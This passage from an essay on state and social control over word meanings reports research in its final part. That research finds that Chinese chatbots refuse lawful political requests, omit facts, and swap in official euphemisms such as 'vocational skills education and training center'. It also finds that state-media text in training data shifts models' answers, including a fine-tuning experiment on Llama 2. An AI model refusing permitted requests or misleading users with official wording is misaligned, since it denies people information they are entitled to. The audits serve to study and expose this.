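The experiment involved students at elite universities, and almost a quarter of them had left the study by the final survey. In practice, it tested only one newspaper. Reading it did not make every belief more accurate, and the encouraged students became too optimistic about American economic growth, for example. The results show that censorship had kept these students from views they would have taken seriously, correct or not.

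### Changed beliefs and changed concepts

None of these three studies measured what people meant by a word. The encouraged students in Chen and Yang's study became more likely to say that living in a democratic society was important. They may have come to care more about the same thing, which would be a change of belief or attitude. Or their concept of "democratic" may have changed, for example from a government that looks after the people to one that voters can remove. Either change would produce the same higher score.

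The German survey has a similar gap, because it measured hostility toward Jews but not how people defined who was Jewish. The Nazis defined Jews by descent, so they counted Klemperer as one although he was a Protestant. A German born in 1932 might have kept that definition for life without any hostility, while another might have hated Jews but thought of them as members of a religion.

Researchers could separate what people think the word "Jew" covers from what they infer from it by describing a baptized man with Jewish grandparents. Asking whether he is a Jew would test the first, and asking whether he can also be a German would test the second. To find out whether the word itself carries contempt, they could describe the same family to two groups, making its background clear to both but using the word "Jewish" with only one. If only that group objected to the family as neighbors, the word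 would be responsible, rather than the information it conveyed. Researchers could then compare the answers of people born before, during and after Nazi rule for evidence of whether their concepts differed.

When speakers have died, the best available evidence of what they meant by a word is dated writing from before and after the change. Private letters would be better than newspapers, which mainly show what editors were allowed to print. Shen's *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid* examines how the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, wrote about foreign aid from 1946 to 2025. Under Mao, the newspaper presented aid as socialist solidarity. Later, it presented aid as good for China's economy and influence, or as a humanitarian duty. The study carefully documents what the party told readers, but it can't show whether "aid" now means something different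 to them.

Shen also tested some of these presentations on 2,954 Chinese internet users. Economic and political arguments made them more favorable to aid, especially if they had seen little news about it before. A companion study, Shen and Huang's *Framing Foreign Aid*, found no average effect, probably because respondents had already heard the official arguments so often. Short experiments are therefore likely to underestimate the effect of propaganda in a state that controls most media channels, because even the comparison group has been exposed to it all their lives.

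### Obedience without belief

A rival view holds that much propaganda isn't meant to persuade anybody. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen developed it by studying Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000. Official texts called him the country's "premier pharmacist", among other things. Wedeen writes in *Ambiguities of Domination* that most Syrians, including the people who wrote such claims, did not believe them.

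Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, argues that the regime benefited because the praise was unbelievable. People repeat plausible praise for many reasons, but when a whole country repeats absurd praise, everyone can see that the regime can make people obey. Each person who joins in also becomes a little complicit and, like the Komsomol members at their vote, can't see who shares his doubts. Jokes broke down this isolation because people who laughed together learned that none of them believed the praise, though they also learned that they were all still obeying.

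In *Acting "As If"* (1998), Wedeen describes an officer who ordered soldiers to tell him their dreams. One said he had seen the leader crush the sun and then light up the sky with his own face. Others continued in the same style until a soldier called M said he had dreamed that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. He was beaten and discharged for it. Since nobody can check a dream, the officer must have been testing whether the men would make up the right thing, not whether they were sincere. Wedeen heard the story from a friend of M's. Her wider argument rests on two and a half years in Syria and interviews with more than 100 people. This is good evidence of how the system felt to them, but it can't show what share of Syrians believed the praise.

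Experiments in China support part of her argument. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Haifeng Huang showed people heavy-handed messages from a government campaign running at the time. The messages lowered their opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest. If propaganda worked only by persuasion, lowering people's opinion of the government should not have made them less willing to protest. Huang expects the messages to help the state only in the short term, because the lost respect will matter once the state's power weakens.

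Other propaganda does persuade people. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* tested rousing nationalist videos in China. Viewers became more hostile to foreigners, and the effect was still present five to seven days later. They were also more willing to sign a petition demanding that Japan apologize for its conduct in the Second World War. Display also can't explain the German survey, since nobody in 1996 had anything to gain by obeying Hitler.

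Syrian-style displays of obedience also require words to keep their ordinary meaning. If "pharmacist" had come to mean whoever rules the country, calling Asad the premier pharmacist would have been simply true and would not have tested anyone's obedience. This kind of propaganda may do great harm, but it gives the regime a reason not to change what words mean.

### Does control have to work to be wrong?

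The Chinese case suggests that a monopoly of channels need not be complete to be effective. Software to get around the censorship cost between nothing and $25 a month, but by one estimate only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for it. If almost everything people read and hear comes from one party, most of them may never look for a rival word or opinion, even when they could find one. But a monopoly doesn't guarantee success, as when the Nazis' antisemitic broadcasts backfired.

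Suppressing alternatives affected what the Beijing students thought, since many of them changed their minds when they encountered those alternatives. This is a serious objection to suppression even if some of their new opinions were mistaken, because it had denied them the chance to compare. Suppression probably has the same effect on the meanings of words, but this is untested.

Some attempts plainly fail. Germans kept using words that editors had been directed to avoid, as Glunk acknowledges in the title of his study. If no concept changed, there was no illegitimate change of concept, but the attempt can still be illegitimate. The leading members of the dictionary institute would still have gone to prison for their work if every Ukrainian pupil had gone on saying *mirylo* for a map's scale. Failure alone doesn't make an attempt illegitimate. Many planetary scientists ignored the 2006 definition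 of "planet", and the astronomers who voted for it had wronged nobody by proposing it.

An imposed meaning has more victims when it spreads. The victims of a failed attempt are mainly the people the authorities silenced or punished. A meaning that spreads also wrongs people who were never threatened, such as the girl with the 1935 textbook, who could not have known that there had been another word to choose.

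## Philosophers' accounts of illegitimate control over concepts

Philosophers give different explanations of what makes control over concepts wrong. Some object to the power to impose a concept, whatever the concept is. Others object to the new meaning, or to the aims of the people promoting it. One account concerns what speakers can no longer say, and applies even when nobody intended that loss.

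### The power to impose concepts

Queloz and Bieber think that in a free society it ought to be hard to get a better concept adopted, though people who write about conceptual engineering usually regret this difficulty. They say a state could make it easy by setting up an institution that decided which concepts people should use and enforced its decisions. They offer two arguments against giving anyone that power over a whole society.

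The first draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who called her position "the liberalism of fear" because it starts from the memory of what powerful people have done to weaker ones.

1. People with power often abuse it unless something prevents them.
2. A power to make everyone adopt better concepts is also a power to make everyone adopt worse ones.
3. A liberal society does not leave such a power unchecked.
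4. So a society that gives someone this power is to that extent not liberal, even if its first holders use it well.

The argument applies to private companies as well as governments, because Shklar cared about the difference between the weak and the powerful, wherever the power came from.

Queloz and Bieber argue that imposing a concept is not always milder than imposing a belief. People can still decide what to believe with the concept, but a well-designed one can leave only one reasonable conclusion. Suppose a ruling party teaches everyone that "legitimate government" means government by the party that won the revolution. Citizens may ask whether their government is legitimate, but anyone who understands the phrase will have to answer yes.

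Their second argument is about consent.

1. A democratic government needs the consent of the people it governs.
2. Whether people consent depends on the concepts they use to tell legitimate uses of power from illegitimate ones.
3. Whoever controls those concepts can therefore produce consent.
4. Consent that a government has produced in this way does not limit the government, so it isn't real consent.

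Voting on the concepts would not solve the problem. Queloz and Bieber imagine a country with open elections and a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering. In the first election, voters judge the government by standards they already had, but after a few more, many judge it by standards the ministry has taught them. Officials still count the votes honestly, but the government is less and less likely to be voted out.

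Both arguments concern an extreme case, full control over everybody's concepts. Queloz and Bieber say that the arguments become weaker as the control decreases, and that other reasons can outweigh them. This makes the arguments easier to accept but less helpful with a borderline case, such as a ministry that controls only schoolbooks.

### Three checks

Queloz and Bieber accept such control within a profession, as with medicine's International Classification of Diseases, but they want three checks on it. The body exercising it should be confined to a particular domain. It should say openly that it is changing a concept, as the astronomers did when they voted on "planet". And it should be accountable, as a professional association is when its members can vote out its leaders.

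The checks support one another. If a medical body controls only the names of diseases, patients and journalists can judge its work with other words, such as "careless" and "unfair". If it also controlled those words, a vote on its leaders would be a weaker check.

Schools are a harder case, because children learn arithmetic under some compulsion and can't dismiss their teachers. Queloz and Bieber accept this compulsion, but reject equally heavy-handed teaching of political concepts, because a liberal democracy respects people's freedom to understand "justice" or "equality" differently from each other and from the state. They admit that it is hard to say in general which ways of spreading concepts are legitimate. Reasoned argument can't be the only legitimate way, since somebody's power has helped to spread nearly every concept we have.

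The first two checks do little without the third. The Soviet bulletins on Ukrainian technical terms roughly met the first two, but the people who objected could not remove the officials in charge.

### When the old concept is the harmful one

Making concepts hard to change also protects bad ones. *Criticizing Language* (Hinton, 2024) gives the example of the legal meaning of "rape", which once excluded a husband forcing his wife to have sex. Women in such marriages had no reason to want that meaning to be hard to change.

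Queloz and Bieber reply, first, that their argument is mainly about abuses of power, and that oppressive concepts are only one product of such abuses and hardly the worst. This reply would have done little for the wife. Their second and better reply is that a new power to impose concepts would probably go to people who were already powerful, and they tend to benefit from the concepts that oppress others. If a country had set up a ministry of concepts while its law still protected such husbands, the men who made that law would probably have run the ministry.

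Ordinary legislatures and courts did eventually change the law, without a government body in charge of concepts. But change through persuasion is slow, and the old concept continues to harm people in the meantime. Queloz and Bieber can accept this, because they claim only that there is a reason to keep such changes difficult, not that this reason is always decisive.

### Persuasion and its substitutes

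The philosopher Christian Nimtz thinks Queloz and Bieber overstate the risk because they consider only one method, control from the top. He describes another, which relies on people's habit of following others whose judgment they trust. Suppose some psychiatrists want the public to stop saying "depression" for ordinary sadness. They first look for people whose usage others follow or might follow, such as family doctors and health journalists, and persuade them by argument that the narrower meaning is better. They then persuade the public to take this group as a guide on the word, and tell people how the group uses it. Finally, they persuade the public that the group has good reasons. Nobody is forced, but many people will change how they speak without having settled the question for themselves, just as most people haven't settled for themselves what "fish" should mean.

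Nimtz concedes that this won't work for a word such as "liberal", because the opposing camps trust different people. He also describes a dark version of the method, in which a like-minded group declares itself the authority on a word, treats any refusal to follow it as an intolerable offense, and threatens anyone who refuses with a campaign to disgrace them. This version doesn't need a government ministry, and it may often work better than the honest version.

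Queloz and Bieber ultimately ask that conceptual change require persuasion, and the honest method does require it, so their disagreement with Nimtz is smaller than it looks. Nimtz's criticism is still a useful correction, because getting a whole society to adopt a concept isn't illiberal in itself, and people can be coerced into adopting one without the state's involvement.

Other methods lie between persuasion and force. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, describes reformers who shape other people's concepts to improve how those people reason and what they notice, without consulting them or arguing with them openly. A health service might do this by quietly renaming a disease so patients feel less ashamed of it. The patients may well be better off, but nobody asked them, and those who preferred the old name never heard the case for the new one.

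Open persuasion requires reasons, and Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks what counts as a reason to adopt a concept. A new concept has to serve concerns that people had before the reformer proposed it, and greater precision often isn't enough. In an analogy Queloz takes from Wittgenstein, someone who asks for a bread knife won't be grateful for a razor blade just because the blade is sharper.

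Queloz illustrates this with a dispute between Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Williams objected that people care about liberty because they don't want to be in someone else's power. He argued that a new definition would not change this and would only hide from them that more equality can sometimes reduce their liberty. Dworkin made the proposal openly and Williams could answer it, so nobody was wronged. Newspeak's version of "free" has the same fault in a much worse form, since its speakers may still hate being in the Party's power.

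### Marques on perverted meanings

In *Amelioration vs Perversion*, Marques (2020) asks how to tell an improvement in meaning from a corruption of it. To show that good intentions guarantee little, she quotes a Soviet citizen who had doubts about the Five Year Plan but accepted it, believing that a great new society could not be built voluntarily.

Marques offers two definitions of a perversion. Under her causal definition, a revision perverts a word if it makes people worse off. This is hard to apply in advance, since nobody can foresee all the effects of a change. Her constitutive definition avoids this difficulty. It concerns words such as "democracy" that describe something and also presuppose that it is valuable. A speaker perverts such a word by applying it to something that plainly lacks the valued features, but still presenting it as having the value. This weakens the value while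 appearing to uphold it.

Marques's main example comes from the writer Masha Gessen. Soviet voters had to go to the polling place, where they received a ballot with one name already filled in for each office and put it into a box in full view of everyone. The state called this the "free expression of citizen will". According to Gessen, the phrase discredited real elections in advance and left people without words for what they had done. Marques adds that such uses are hard to criticize, because an official can ask, "How can you be against free elections?", and the critic, who is not against free elections, has no quick reply.

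This explains better than the other accounts how a word can be emptied of meaning and keep its force, since the officials were relying on the approval that "free" still carried. But the constitutive definition works only where people agree about what a word properly applies to, so it can't settle the dispute over "marriage". People who think that only a man and a woman can marry will say that laws on same-sex marriage misapply the word. Supporters of those laws will say that the old ones left out couples whose relationships have everything that makes marriage valuable.

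The definition also leaves out how a change came about. *Masshtab* applied to the same map scales as *mirylo* and implied no value that they lacked, so replacing *mirylo* with *masshtab* was not a constitutive perversion, even though the government had imprisoned leading compilers of the earlier dictionaries. The replacement might still count as a perversion under the causal definition, but that would be because of its effects on speakers.

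Marques concludes that a permissible revision has no harmful consequences and does not misapply a word in this way. If she means the first condition literally, it rules out too much, because nearly every change of meaning has some bad effect on somebody, even if it is only the trouble of relearning a word.

### Shields on conceptual domination

Matthew Shields's *Conceptual Domination* (2021) objects that philosophers have assumed that everyone who argues about a concept is, like them, trying to find the best view of it. People often argue about concepts to advance interests that have nothing to do with finding the best view. Shields calls it conceptual domination when they try to establish and enforce a concept for such reasons. In a later paper, Shields notes that people with official authority often do this, sometimes in ways that prevent proper inquiry. He advises reformers to check a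 concept's history for attempts to impose it before they try to improve it.

The Nazi order on the word "propaganda" fits this description because it was not an attempt to understand propaganda. Shields's advice also gives some support to the worry about oppressive concepts, since a concept that now seems natural may have spread through an earlier act of domination.

Self-interest alone doesn't make control over a concept illegitimate, however. A trade union that campaigns to widen the legal meaning of "employee" wants better conditions for its members, and it may also be right about the word. Enforcing a meaning makes the control illegitimate, as does trying to stop other people from examining the concept. Shields's account also doesn't apply to the mechanic who told Klemperer how well he had "organized" a repair, because the mechanic passed on the regime's word without trying to make anybody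 use it.

### Losing a meaning without a villain

A change of meaning can harm people even when nobody dominates anyone. In *Hermeneutical disarmament*, Morgan (2024) uses the title phrase to describe people becoming less able to understand or communicate something because a word has changed its meaning. "Hermeneutical" means concerned with interpretation.

Morgan builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on experiences that people have no name for. Wendy Sanford became depressed after giving birth in the 1960s, and she and her husband both saw this as her failing. At a workshop she learned the term "postpartum depression" and could begin to see her depression as a medical condition. Morgan points out that such a gap in vocabulary can reopen after someone fills it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced "emotional labor" for the work of managing one's own feelings to affect someone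 else's, as flight attendants do when they stay friendly to hostile passengers. Popular writers now use the term for housework, childcare and other unnoticed work that falls mainly on women.

In one of Morgan's invented cases, Bella works with customers and struggles to stay friendly with rude ones. She has heard of emotional labor, but only in the new sense, so she thinks of her effort as good manners and of the strain as a sign that she is unsuited to the job. She blames herself, and misses chances to join with her colleagues and ask for proper pay for this part of the work.

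Most changes of meaning do no such harm. When "meat", which once meant food in general, narrowed to animal flesh, people could say "food" instead. Morgan argues that a longer description can't always replace a lost word, because listeners often won't wait for it. He adds that a good new term is hard to find and spread, and that some people, like Bella, never learn the concept at all. This last problem is the most serious, because Bella doesn't know that there is anything to describe.

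Nobody intended the change to "emotional labor", but people sometimes take a word from their opponents on purpose. "Libertarian" used to mean a left-wing anarchist who opposed private property. Murray Rothbard, who defended private property, was delighted that his side had "captured a crucial word from the enemy". The anarchists lost something useful, but they could still complain in print and call themselves "libertarian socialists", and few people would equate Rothbard's success with Newspeak. So losing a usable meaning is a harm, but it does not make a change illegitimate.

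Morgan thinks that deliberately taking a word away can be justified. Since same-sex marriage became legal, someone who believes that the union of a man and a woman has a unique value no longer has a single word for it. Morgan welcomes this, because the old meaning helped people to deny equal rights to gay couples. The argument depends on whose goals are good, and Morgan accepts that people will disagree about that. Marques's warning about good intentions therefore applies. A government convinced that its critics were wicked could use the same argument to take away their words, as could the compilers of Newspeak.

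A safer defense of the marriage laws is that their opponents can still say what they think. They can speak of "a union of one man and one woman" or, as some do, of "biblical marriage", and they can campaign to have the laws repealed. This defense doesn't require deciding first that the opponents deserve to lose the word.

### Accepted changes under the seven marks

The table applies the seven marks to three changes that most people accept, to test whether any mark is sufficient: the ICD, the new legal definitions of "rape" and "marriage", and the term "sexual harassment". Morgan mentions that feminists coined "sexual harassment" deliberately, through consciousness-raising, in which women compared their experiences. The table's judgments concern democracies and are necessarily rough.

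| Mark | ICD | New legal definitions | "Sexual harassment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monopoly of channels | Yes, in official medical records | Yes, in the courts of a jurisdiction | No |
| 2. Suppression of alternatives | Slight: other names drop out of records, but doctors can argue for them | Slight: courts drop the old meaning, but anyone can defend it | No |
| 3. Punishment for deviation | Mild: an insurer may reject a claim | Yes, for officials who won't apply the new meaning | No |
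| 4. Concealment | No | No | No |
| 5. Lack of accountability | Partly: patients have little say | No: voters can replace legislators | Yes: nobody elected the women who coined it |
| 6. Self-serving change | No | Not usually | No: it helped its authors but did not shield them from judgment |
| 7. Emptying of terms | No | No | No |

The ICD and the legal definitions share the first three marks with the historical cases, at least to some degree. A registrar who refuses to marry two women because "marriage" used to mean something else may lose their job. That is a penalty for acting on an old meaning, but most people accept that officials must apply the law as it stands. So a monopoly within a field, the removal of an old meaning from official use and some kinds of penalty can't by themselves make a change of meaning illegitimate.

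The change in the meaning of "rape" can send a man to prison, as the label "kulak" could. But he goes to prison for what he did, and he can still insist that it wasn't rape. Unlike a peasant sentenced by a troika, he also has a legal definition and a court where he can argue that it doesn't cover his case.

Hinton calls the change in the meaning of "rape" a persuasive definition, because the word came to cover more acts but kept the condemnation it already carried. He warns that even well-meant attempts to change attitudes through subtle changes of meaning are questionable, but he thinks this change followed a shift in people's views of marriage and women's sexual autonomy and did not produce it. He also reports four rules for judging persuasive definitions, from a paper by Pruś and Aberdein. Others should treat the definition as an argument, its proposer has the burden of proof, there must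 be a sufficient reason to replace the existing meaning, and the occasion must be one that allows such a definition. A parliament can satisfy all four rules by debating a bill in public. The public never hears the argument for a definition sent to magazine editors in a confidential newsletter, so that definition can't satisfy all four.

The term "sexual harassment" shows that lack of accountability is not sufficient for illegitimacy either. The women who coined it answered to nobody outside their movement, but they had no power that needed a check, because anyone could ignore the term. Legislators who later wrote it into law did have such power, but voters could remove them.

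None of the three changes is self-serving in the sense of the sixth mark, though reclaiming insults such as "queer" is. None of them empties a word of meaning either, but other acceptable changes may. "Gaslighting" means a form of abuse that makes victims doubt their own grasp of reality, but people increasingly use it for any lie. Nobody has imposed this change, but it would be a loss if it continued until the word still sounded sinister but had no clear test for when it applies.

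Concealment is the strongest candidate for a feature that is enough by itself to make a change of meaning illegitimate, since people can't object to a change that someone is hiding from them. But some concealed changes are minor. A health service that quietly renames a disease to spare its patients shame has done something questionable, though far less serious than the Nazi orders.

The new Ukrainian technical terms show that an abuse need not be self-serving, empty a word of meaning or hide its purpose. The Nazis' new sense of "heroism" spread without their having to punish people who kept the old one. Nimtz's hypothetical case of the dark method suggests that a monopoly isn't necessary either, since a group could frighten people into using a word without controlling any newspapers.

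That leaves suppression of alternatives and lack of accountability, which are present in both the Nazi and the Soviet cases. Marques remarks that one partner in a relationship can pervert a phrase such as "good friend", which may be a counterexample. Someone might insist, for example, that a good friend never asks where the money went. This is manipulative even if the other person is free to argue and to leave. But it is a private wrong, and it becomes much worse if the manipulator also cuts the victim off from everyone who uses the phrase in the ordinary way. So both marks may well be necessary for government abuse of this kind, though a handful of historical cases can't prove it. Mild forms of them can't be sufficient, because the ICD has a little of each.

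### Calling a reform "Orwellian"

People can also use comparisons with Newspeak to avoid an argument. Someone who dislikes a new legal definition or a newspaper's ban on a slur can call it Orwellian without saying what is wrong with it. This works much like the question "How can you be against free elections?" The reformer, who doesn't want to defend Newspeak, has to begin by denying the resemblance, while nobody discusses whether the new meaning is better. "Orwellian" may itself be turning into an emptied term, if people use it for any official wording they dislike.

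Some changes do resemble Newspeak, though, and a reformer who dismisses every such complaint as a rhetorical trick is avoiding an argument too. Under the rules Hinton reports, anyone who proposes a new definition must justify it. It seems fair to expect anyone who accuses reformers of Newspeak to justify the accusation by saying what the reformers did.

Suppose an opponent of same-sex marriage says that a new law has turned "marriage" into Newspeak. She may mean only that the law stretches the word. It does, but people also stretched "complete human being" when they began to include slaves and women. If she means that the government hid the change or silenced its critics, that is a serious charge, and evidence about how the law was passed could show whether it is true. Or she may mean that she has lost the word for something she values. Morgan agrees that she has, and the law's supporters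 should tell her why they think the loss was worth it.

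## State control of vocabulary in AI language models

Millions of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about history, politics and the meanings of words. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A government can get its own wording into the answers by making rules about what models may write, as China's government does. It can also fill the web with its wording, which developers then collect and use to train their models, often without knowing where it came from. This second method can affect companies that the government has no authority over.

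### China's rules for chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but not to models that companies and universities develop without offering them to the public. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that, among other things, incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

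In China, a company that offers a language model service is responsible for whatever the model writes. If the company discovers illegal content, it must remove the content, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and be registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies.

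The details of the measures, which contain no list of words, are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which make some of China's best-known models, and a research institute of the police ministry. The standard lists 31 "safety risks". Many of them, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would concern regulators in any country, but the first group consists of violations of socialist core values. At least 90 percent of a model's answers in a sample must be free of all 31 risks.

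An appendix of recommended methods describes how to check this. A company should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. It should also have at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and heroes. The standard's predecessor, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first of these two sets and no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second. A chatbot therefore has to answer many questions about China without harming the nation's image, rather than refuse them all.

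Nazi press directives specified which words editors should use, whereas each Chinese company compiles its own keyword list. A company has good reason to make the list too long, because it can get into trouble for a forbidden answer but is unlikely to suffer for one unnecessary refusal. Users can't easily tell what is on the list. Providers have to tell them about a service's limitations, but not about its keywords.

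The standard also stretches the word "safety." The Chinese word, *anquan*, was already broad, covering both safety and security. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a companion draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, with a note that safety here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Someone who hears that a Chinese model has passed its safety assessment may think it was tested for dangers such as bomb recipes, not for harm to the party's reputation. Their approval of safety then extends to censorship they may not know is included.

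The regulator enforces these rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign. According to the report, the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and other companies became more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 topics that people in China may discuss publicly, so a general tendency to refuse does not fully explain it. ChatGLM was the only one of the four Chinese models released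 before the 2023 measures took effect. This suggests that the measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower rate just as well.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more careful design. They wrote each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The four Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

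| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it refused to help with the same petition and pointed the user to official channels. The American models' responses were also more cautious when requests concerned China, though the difference was much smaller. Chinese regulation therefore can't be the only cause.

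The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to help organize people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests to help express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organize people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left much criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together.

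A model may refuse a request even though it has the relevant concept. Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of acting on them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they distinguished criticism from organizing 95.2 percent of the time. Yet when asked to act on the requests, the four models together had refused 42 percent of those that only criticized the government, and they had often refused those about organizing too.

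A language model that refuses a request is unlikely to change what the user means by a word. If a woman asks for help with a petition and the model refuses, she still knows what a petition is. She has also learned that the subject is sensitive, and she might look for help elsewhere.

### Omissions and official wording

An answer that leaves something out gives a reader little reason to look elsewhere. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers missed the main facts completely, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, scored about the same as the American models. Some errors may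 also come from a lack of information rather than censorship, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1 and reports few outright refusals but substantial suppression in the content of the answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23 percent of the political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with about 2 percent in English. An audit that counts only refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

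The most direct evidence about vocabulary comes from models that describe pictures. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues asked nine models, including four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, about images on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the protests of 1989. They asked in both Chinese and English. Two other AI models judged whether each of the 21,708 answers favored the Chinese government's account over the documented record.

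| Model | Refused to answer | Favored the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Across all nine models, about three quarters of the answers that favored the official account replaced a sensitive description with a harmless one. A column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing became a "military parade", and a detention facility became a "vocational skills education and training center". The flag of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, became "a flag of Taiwan Province". Like "resettlement" in Nazi documents, these phrases mislead only readers who take them in their ordinary sense. A reader who believes that a building is a training center has no reason to ask when the people in it will be released.

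These figures are rough. Human experts often disagreed about whether an answer favored the official account. Each AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts had marked, so the true rates may be higher. The newer Qwen models also wrote answers about four times as long as the oldest one, which gave them more room for official phrases. All the models were small, and the trend comes from a single company's models.

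The two sets of test questions may help explain the trend. As a company gets better at making a model answer the permitted questions, the model should refuse less often, and official wording is the safest way for it to answer. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A comparison published by NIST, the US national standards institute, found that DeepSeek's 2025 models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but its result agrees with the academic audits.

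### State media in the training text

Yang and colleagues also tested two models from outside China. Their answers favored the official account 1.6 percent of the time in English and 6.4 percent of the time in Chinese. The models' developers were not following Chinese rules, so the difference needs another explanation.

One likely explanation is the Chinese text that such models learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They began with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on Chinese government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long sequences of words that matched these articles. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched, some 41 times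 as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent for some search terms.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the wording. A developer who removed all of those sites from the collection would therefore keep most of the matching documents.

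Commercial companies don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested what the companies' models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive twenty-word phrases from state media and checked whether it produced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

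Researchers tested whether scripted Chinese news articles change a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on only 6,400 of these articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same topics had a weaker effect.

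One question produced something close to a change of meaning. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model called it an autocratic country. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country, because its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". That answer stretches the word by counting a one-party state as a democracy, without claiming that Chinese voters can remove their government. A single answer can't show how the model would use "democratic" elsewhere, and articles added at the end of training may influence a model more than the same articles mixed in from the start. But the example shows how a word could acquire an official sense in a model without anybody writing a rule about it.

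Waight and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When another AI model judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger difference, with the answer to the Chinese-language question rated more favorable 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o.

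The last study covered 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 percent of their language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more favorably models tended to answer questions about its government in its own language compared with the same questions in English. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about their governments for many reasons. But together with the Chinese experiments, it makes influence through training text the most plausible explanation.

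Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Before the article appeared in *Nature* in 2026, the team repeated three of the studies on the newest models and found the same pattern. The newer models completed phrases from state media more often than the older ones.

Languages with little text on the web are probably the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and measures how much of the web text used to train language models comes from state media. For Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China, the share is as high as 17.8 percent.

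The Chinese government wrote its scripts to persuade newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues think that the effect on language models has so far been unintended. Now that they have documented the effect, governments have a reason to produce such text to influence models.

Developers can try to filter state propaganda out of training text, as the makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, did with Russian propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law punishes people for contradicting the state on certain topics, so Russian web pages on those topics do not show what Russians would write if they were free to. The filter also removes a point of view, as Russian censors do, but the developers published the filter and their reasons, and anyone who objects can use another model.

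### The American order on "woke AI"

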